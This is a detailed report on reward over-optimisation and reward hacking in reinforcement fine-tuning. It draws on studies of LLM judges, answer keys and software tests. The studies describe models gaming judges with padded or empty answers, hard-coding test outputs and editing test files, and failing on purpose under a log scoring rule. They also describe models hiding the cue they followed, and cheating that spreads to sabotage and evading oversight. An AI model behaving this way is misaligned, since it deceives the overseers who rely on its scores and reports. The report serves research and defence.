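best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

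Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is set to zero. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast it erodes. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

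Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons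 to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted answers and did no reinforcement learning. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold standard for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Few customers train a reward model from comparisons. Most write instructions for an existing judge model, so they can't reuse the constants in these formulas. The rise and fall might still occur, but checking this requires experiments with rubrics.

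### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran that test at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For every criterion, the judge model decided only whether the answer met it, and the reward was

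(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric assigns a weight of 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to giving the dose and −2 to inventing a study. An answer that names the right drug, omits the dose and invents nothing earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7, because avoiding the invention counts for 2 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics with only positive weights, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

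They ran each subject twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A reference panel of three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward therefore came from the judge, not the rubric.

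To see what the training was teaching, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test questions in each subject. They looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge passed at one checkpoint but had not passed at the one before. The exploitation rate is

weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
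|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The high starting level in science probably reflects the judge more than the training. Before any training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed about 20 per cent of all science criteria by the panel's standard, against 10 per cent in medicine. The later rise came with training and has two possible causes. The model may have produced more answers that the judge wrongly credited, or it may have run out of real improvements, which would make false credits a larger share of the new ones. The rate can't distinguish between these causes because it measures the share of new credits that are false, not how many false credits the model has accumulated.

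The panel's reward is easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. It then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Judged by the panel's reward, the last 200 steps were over-optimisation, but the final model still met more of the rubric than the starting model.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria from doctors. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training or the panel, marked the responses. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its earlier gain, but the loss is about 19 per cent based on the scores they list. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

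Using a larger model did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat run, but the rate rose at all three sizes.

The result matters for customers who follow Microsoft's suggestion to use a cheap judge for early trials and a stronger one later. A short trial with a cheap judge can reveal faults in a rubric, but a customer who continues training from the trial's last checkpoint keeps whatever the model learned from the cheap judge.

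### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's reason for passing it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it, then wrote one sentence on the cause of the error. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size.

In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. One of the rubrics asks for at least three symptoms of a disease, and a judge that makes this error would pass an answer with two. The top mark in the Copernicus rubric also has two conditions, since an explanation must be factually correct and fully in line with the policy.

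In 35 per cent, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had not stated it. For example, a criterion may require a recommendation and the reason for it. If the answer gives only the recommendation, the judge fills in the reason.

In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted something close to the required content. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge that matches only the topic would pass a general remark about blood changes in pregnancy.

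The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three errors were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Clearer instructions may not prevent these errors, which persisted even though Mahmoud and colleagues had told every judge to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, except for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including".

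### A stopping signal without a second judge

Three strong judges for every criterion at every checkpoint cost a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the trained model itself. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, drew ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

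average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it (invented values), a gap of −0.4. If the gap later shrinks to −0.2, the model's ordinary answers have become more like the answers it gives when it can read the rubric.

The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint by this gap gave a panel reward at most 0.13 per cent below the best across the three model sizes.

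Mahmoud and colleagues checked that the rubric-guided answers, which serve as the target, did not deteriorate. On medical questions, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric, against 0.25 when it did not. Many of the criteria contain the facts that a good answer needs, which helps explain the gap.

The calculation requires the model's token probabilities and access to several checkpoints. A customer who trains an open-weight model has both, but a customer of a closed service may not. The signal also does not measure anything the rubric leaves out, because its target is the answer that best follows the rubric.

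### What a better judge cannot repair

In the runs with the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together, so the judge was applying the rubric much as the panel did. To test whether the answers had improved, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference models compare the final medical model with the starting model on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it.

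On 432 questions, the judges reached a clear majority both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 373 of these questions with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 355 without it. On 304 of the questions, or 70 per cent, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The judges without the rubric also scored several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
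|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

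A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but it is much harder to list every way the answer could be wordy, misleading or beside the point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, qualities left out of the reward get worse when they compete with rewarded ones for a limited resource, which in this case is the reader's attention.

Longer answers may explain the loss of factual correctness. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question across checkpoints, those that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly varied with the number of criteria met (a correlation of −0.01). The judges' scale for factual correctness counts errors, giving a score of 5 for one or two errors and 1 for five or more. A longer answer therefore scores lower even if each sentence is as reliable as before, though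 a patient reading it would still see more false statements.

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. This favoured the starting model wherever training had produced long lists with errors. With different instructions, the judges might have preferred it less, but the growth in length is a count and doesn't depend on any judge.

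The stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 scored answers without the rubric, the overall loss in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31, but the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting model.

The medical model's overall mark also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. This difference is more likely to come from the questions, on which the answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three, than from the HealthBench rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the smaller decline as consistent with the greater weight those rubrics give to absence criteria (22.5 per cent), but the model never trained on them, and the judges who gave these marks didn't see them.

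Showing that the imbalance causes the decline would require training on the same questions with different weights or added penalties, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes each rubric as one estimate of what makes a good answer, and a model that exploits the rubric as overfitted to that estimate. Rubric dropout, which withholds part of the rubric during training, is one attempt to prevent this.

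### Can models serve as the reference?

One objection to these experiments is that the reference judges are language models too. They will miss hacking that exploits a bias they share with the training judge, and their own biases may lead them to flag hacking where an expert would see improvement.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their design measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and what people want. They gave the example of human raters who choose an answer because it appears to match their intention when it does not. No comparison between two reward models can detect that kind of error.

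Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each subject. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights "pass" and "fail" equally.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

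These figures support the comparison between the weak judge and the panel, since the panel's members agree with experts more often than the weak judge does. They give much less support to the claim that 15 to 28 per cent of the new credits under the strong judge were false. The strong judge matches the experts about as well as the panel does, so the expert data don't show which is right when the two disagree. A unanimous panel is no better on this measure, at 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

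Experts also disagree with one another, and the panel's scores are in the range other researchers report for agreement between people. But the experts in this comparison marked answers from GPT-4 models. The panel may be less reliable on the trained model's answers, which were much longer and had adapted to a judge.

Researchers can get around the objection by planting a fault in the reward, so that they know what the model should not be learning. They can also study answers so empty that nobody needs a second judge to reject them.

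### Planting a known bias in the judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a flaw into the reward. One judge model scored each answer against a rubric. A second checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward when it found it. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. When two answers had the same rubric score, training favored the one with the feature.

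Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each of the four biases on two datasets, an instruction-following dataset and the medical dataset HealthBench. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The model did not learn to use blessings in the instruction task or the special layout in the medical task. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely in those runs for the reward to reinforce them.

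The six onsets of hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues set the onset at the first step where the planted bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Because hacking has no sharp starting point, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

Much of the difference in timing followed from how often the feature occurred in good answers at the start. This was measured by the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

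| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset. When a feature often accompanies good answers, the update reinforces it along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, so the rubric score worked against it for hundreds of steps. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the mechanism is consistent with the group-relative calculation.

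Once hacking began, it spread quickly except in the layout run. When asked directly for the planted features, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in only 66 per cent of attempts and the others in at least 95 per cent. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to how fast hacking spread. In the layout run, the share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent whatever the bonus.

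The hacked models also did worse on tests than a model trained without a planted bias. On IFBench, which tests instruction-following, the starting model scored 31.7, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the three trained with planted biases scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praise model fell to 36.1. The model that had learned to use particular words scored 44.4, and the one that had learned to include blessings scored 43.2. Both gained much less than the model trained without a planted bias, but a customer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen a slight improvement.

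Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a language model as judge, showed little of this damage. The self-praise model from the instruction task scored 10.5, above the starting model (10.3) and the model without a planted bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the test's judge may give higher scores to the same patterns that the planted bias rewarded. If so, the objection to reference judges also applies to published benchmarks.

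Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that can search training logs and run calculations. They gave it the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. By comparing early and late answers, it found the onset of hacking in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

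The testbed's rubric judge, which supplies the clean score, has its own biases, which nobody has measured. But the experimenters know which feature earned the bonus, so the feature's spread can't be explained by judges disagreeing about quality. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over to real judges, which may reward a stray feature by much less than half a point or only occasionally.

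### Empty answers that judges accept

Sometimes a judge model's mistakes are obvious to a reader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked these as correct even though it had been given the correct answer.

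Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
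| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. OpenAI recommends testing a judge on answers of known quality before training. A judge could pass that test and still reward worthless strings, such as a single colon, unless the test includes them.

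A larger judge was not always safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had few false acceptances and good agreement, while the 32- and 72-billion models had more false acceptances. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false acceptance rate of the 72-billion model from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

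Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptances from 87.6 per cent to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. On open-domain reasoning questions it cut them only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs to see the question in that setting. The Copernicus judge doesn't see the question, so it may be harder to fool with an empty answer.

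To build the repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, the researchers took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge rejected nearly all the test strings, although none of them had been in the added data, and it matched GPT-4o in its agreement with people. The repair covers empty openings but does not address long, fluent answers that are wrong.

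A judge may accept a string that the model never learns to produce during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested seven judges with fourteen kinds of empty answer, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers were of any of these kinds. Runs from this natural starting point showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

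To study exploitation at all, Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model to produce the strings occasionally. They then predicted the outcome from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers per step that contain it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and passes the judge half the time has an exposure of about 2.6. Some kind of empty answer took hold in 12 of the 33 runs with taught strings. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it also had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6 of those runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

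All 12 cases involved hard questions, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such questions, an accepted empty answer is often the only success in its group and gets a large weight. On questions that the model usually solved, it never adopted the same strings. Newer judges also accept fewer of these strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge from 2026, accepted essentially one of the fourteen.

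Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed although nobody had taught their model the strings. Perhaps the model often began its solutions with "Solution" or "Thought process:" and only had to stop early to produce an empty answer. How often that happens varies with the model and the prompt, and a customer can measure it on a few thousand answers before training.

The length of the job also matters. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern had been rewarded in 234 to 804 answers before it took hold. In a 20-step job with about 500 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1 per cent of answers and passes the judge 60 per cent of the time would be rewarded about 60 times if it stayed that common. Reinforcement would make the pattern more common, and other settings would change the threshold, but an empty answer would probably have to be fairly common from the start to take over in so short a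 job.

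## Experiments with answer keys, rules and software tests as the reward

Judge models accept empty answers and overlook missing details, so a customer might prefer a reward that involves no judgement. A program can compare an answer with a key, apply a fixed rule or run software tests. It gives the same answer the same score every time and is not swayed by fluent wording. This makes the reward objective, though not necessarily safe.

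A test program can be free of bugs and still reward a wrong solution. Suppose a customer wants a function that returns the number of days in any month, and tests it on January, April and February 2023. A function that stores 31, 30 and 28 for those three inputs would pass every test even if it failed on all other inputs, such as May or February in a leap year.

A program can also check the right thing badly. For example, the exact-match check treats 1 and 1.0 as different answers, and a good set of tests may be in a file that the model can edit. In these cases the customer has to fix the program, whereas the days-in-a-month function needs more tests. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that AI developers have encountered reward hacking when training models on coding tasks.

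### When a wrong answer costs nothing

The simplest answer-key reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a chance p of being right, guessing gets an average reward of p, which is more than the 0 for admitting ignorance, however small p is. The program counts right answers accurately, but most customers also care how many of the other answers are false.

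OpenAI's advice to make tasks hard to guess lowers p, the chance that a guess is right, but doesn't change which choice earns more reward. The labels in its own sample data for the Copernicus questionnaire are easy to guess. Four of the six rows are labeled "yes" and two "needs review", so a model that always answered "yes" would get the label right two-thirds of the time.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let t be the confidence below which the customer would rather hear "I don't know", and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

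p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. A model that is 90 per cent sure gains 0.6 on average by answering, and one that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6. The customer can also choose the penalty based on the harm a wrong answer would do. If a false assurance does nine times as much damage as a correct one does good, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 0.9.

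Some platforms may accept only scores between 0 and 1. There, giving 1 to a right answer, t to "I don't know" and 0 to a wrong answer creates the same incentive. The group-relative update does not depend on the scale of the scores, so both versions train the model identically. The table shows the effect on one group of four answers.

| Answer | Score without penalty | Weight | Score with penalty of 3 | Weight |
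|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.76 |
| Right | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −3 | −1.68 |

Without the penalty, the update discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages the wrong answer. With the penalty, the three attempts have an average weight of −0.05, so the model becomes slightly more likely to answer "I don't know". This is what the customer asked for, because only two in three attempts were right, below the threshold of three in four.

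A high penalty for wrong answers can backfire when a model is still weak at the task. If the model is right one time in five on most questions, "I don't know" scores higher on average than an attempted answer on nearly all of them. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score and the model learns nothing more about solving the problem.

### Questions that have no answer

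Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training affects a model when wrong guesses carry no penalty. They trained four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know, but every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

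After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, already answered most of the unanswerable word problems before training, when it refused 30 per cent of them. Afterwards it refused 8 per cent.

To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" scored 1. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make these from solvable problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. One altered problem asks which number someone erased from a run of consecutive integers but omits where the run starts. The model assumed a run of 18 numbers and answered 37 after ordinary training, but replied that it didn't know after the mixed training.

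| Model | Word problems refused, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions refused, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

All the questions behind these figures were unanswerable, so a higher number is better. The smallest model's figures hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most five points on four of the five tests and by up to ten on the fifth, which has only 40 questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell by about ten points.

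The training contained only mathematics, so Shi and colleagues take the factual results to mean that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every test of solvable questions was also mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that refused 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions would still answer the answerable ones. A general habit of refusing non-mathematical questions would produce the same figure.

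The remedy still rewards guessing when the model's estimate of the chance that a question has an answer is close to 1. Let a be that estimate, and p the model's estimated chance of solving the question if it has an answer. Answering earns an average reward of a × p, and refusing earns 1 − a. With a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, refusing is better, at 0.4 against 0.3. With a = 1, refusing earns nothing, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is better. A company whose questions all have answers, some of them too hard for the model, would need the penalty for wrong answers as well.

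The training data and the program that scored answers also had faults. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered problems and accepted about 87 per cent of those from o3-mini, though they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). Some of the rest may still have had an answer, and the reward would then give 0 to a model that found it. The program also recognised only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that correctly explained which fact was missing without using those words scored 0.

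### Rewards for stated confidence

A fixed penalty sets one threshold for all users. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence, q, next to each answer, so that a reader can decide how sure is sure enough. The reward adds a charge for misplaced confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 per cent stated confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p, and it then equals p². The model therefore earns more both by stating its confidence accurately and by answering correctly more often.

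Other scoring rules also reward honest confidence, but they can ruin the answers. With the logarithmic rule, the reward is c plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For an honest model the average is

p + p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this expected reward is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, and is −0.30 at p = 0.34. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, gets exactly 0, so on hard questions the model gets a higher reward by failing on purpose.

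*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next of several numbered options. Under the logarithmic rule, the model quickly learned to name option −1, which doesn't exist, with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0, and so was its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, because it gave zero confidence to answers that were always wrong. Under the Brier rule, the model kept making real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4 per cent and a calibration error of 0.02.

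A customer who compared the two models on calibration alone would have picked the useless one. Even the better model's Brier score of 0.22 was only slightly better than the score of about 0.23 that a model would get by stating 34 per cent confidence in every answer. The better model's average confidence was close to its overall accuracy, but in this task its confidence was barely higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

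Rejecting option −1 would block only the easiest way to exploit the loophole in the logarithmic rule, since any other answer that is sure to be wrong earns the same reward. Replacing that rule with the Brier rule removes the incentive to give such answers.

### When accuracy rises under a useless reward

A rising score can also lead people to credit a reward that contributed nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and co-authors trained models on mathematics with random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes substantial accuracy gains in models such as Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's open-weight model for mathematics. Models from some other families didn't show these gains.

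*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses the same design with three rewards. The random reward gives any answer 1 with probability one half. The inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards the model for repeating its most common wrong answer.

None of these rewards could raise accuracy by teaching the model which answers are right. Under the random reward, the mean score stays near 0.5 whatever the model writes. Under the inverted reward, a rise in accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent would lower the mean score from 0.5 to 0.3. The improvement shows up only on a separate test with correct answers, which is the evidence a careful customer would trust most.

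There are two main explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test questions in its earlier training (contamination) and that almost any further training helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for this recall inside the network. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the further training and right afterwards, but the model could also have improved on that question through better reasoning or luck.

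The other explanation concerns clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. A common setting caps the change at 20 per cent of the old probability. The upper cap for a token at 0.9 is then 1.08, which no probability can reach, while a token at 0.01 stops at 0.012. The updates from random rewards therefore don't quite cancel out, and they can push the model towards what it already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. Its training problems came from outside the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, to guard against contamination.

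If clipping is the cause, the effect depends on the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 times in 100 and gives many different wrong answers the other 40 times. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question to 100 per cent. If a model's most common answer is wrong, the same training lowers its accuracy. This would be consistent with a gain in one model family and none in another, though it doesn't rule out contamination.

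If experts prefer the trained model, the customer has good reason to use it, but their preference does not yet show that the reward is right. The improvement might come from training of any kind, and it might vanish when the customer moves to another base model, as OpenAI's customers now must. To check how much the reward contributed, the customer can run a control job with random scores. On a service that runs the customer's own code, this takes one line of code and the price of a second run. Only the improvement beyond the control's can be credited to the reward.

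### Loopholes in software tests

Software tests give a model more ways to cheat than an answer key does, because the model writes a program and the reward function runs it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used programming problems from a public collection to build an environment with two easy ways to cheat. A model could write the expected outputs into its program instead of computing them, or it could edit the test files.

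The researchers tried to catch the cheating with hidden tests, a judge model and a check for edited test files, and compared all three with human review. The judge model was very good at spotting clear cases. Hidden tests, the usual remedy for stored answers, added little. Customers who choose a reward to avoid using a judge model may therefore still need one to detect cheating.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in the tests that developers use to compare AI agents, based on past incidents. Like a code reward, these tests are programs that score a model's work. Experienced researchers wrote many of them, so a company writing its first reward has no reason to expect fewer flaws.

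These two studies concern finished models. To see how a loophole affects a model during training, researchers at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and its behaviour also changed in tasks unrelated to programming. Anthropic defined the start of the cheating as the first training step in which more than 2 per cent of attempts succeeded by a trick.

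The model in this experiment was given hints, and Lyu and colleagues likewise had to teach their model the empty answers before it would exploit them. Both experiments show that training reinforces a trick the model already knows, but neither measures how long a customer's model would take to find one without help. Recent models have been trained on a lot of text about software testing, though, so they may need no hint to find a trick such as editing a test file.

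A faulty answer key can also teach a model a shortcut. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a training experiment at Scale AI in which questions included a cue such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". The reward gave credit for the answer in the cue even when it was wrong. The models learned to follow the cue, and most of the time they gave reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the cue. Something similar could happen at a company if the staff who wrote the reference answers tended to agree with whatever opinion the question contained. Checking for an exact match against that key would give repeatable scores, but it would reward the model for agreeing with the opinion.

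The paper *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* directly tested whether a habit of cheating carries over to new tasks, but it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement. Models trained on examples of cheating that did little harm also cheated on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. The models may have realised that these were tests, which makes the result hard to apply to real use. Reinforcement might also give a different result, because it strengthens the model's own answers instead of teaching it from examples that someone else wrote.

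### How often current models cheat

The more often a model cheats before training, the sooner training can reinforce the cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in its scoring code. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked. Other groups have since measured how often models cheat.

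On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with a test for reward hacking. The five models with the lowest rates cheated in 0.7 to 9.5 per cent of cases. They were Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. The announcement gives no figures for the worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private testing to AI developers.

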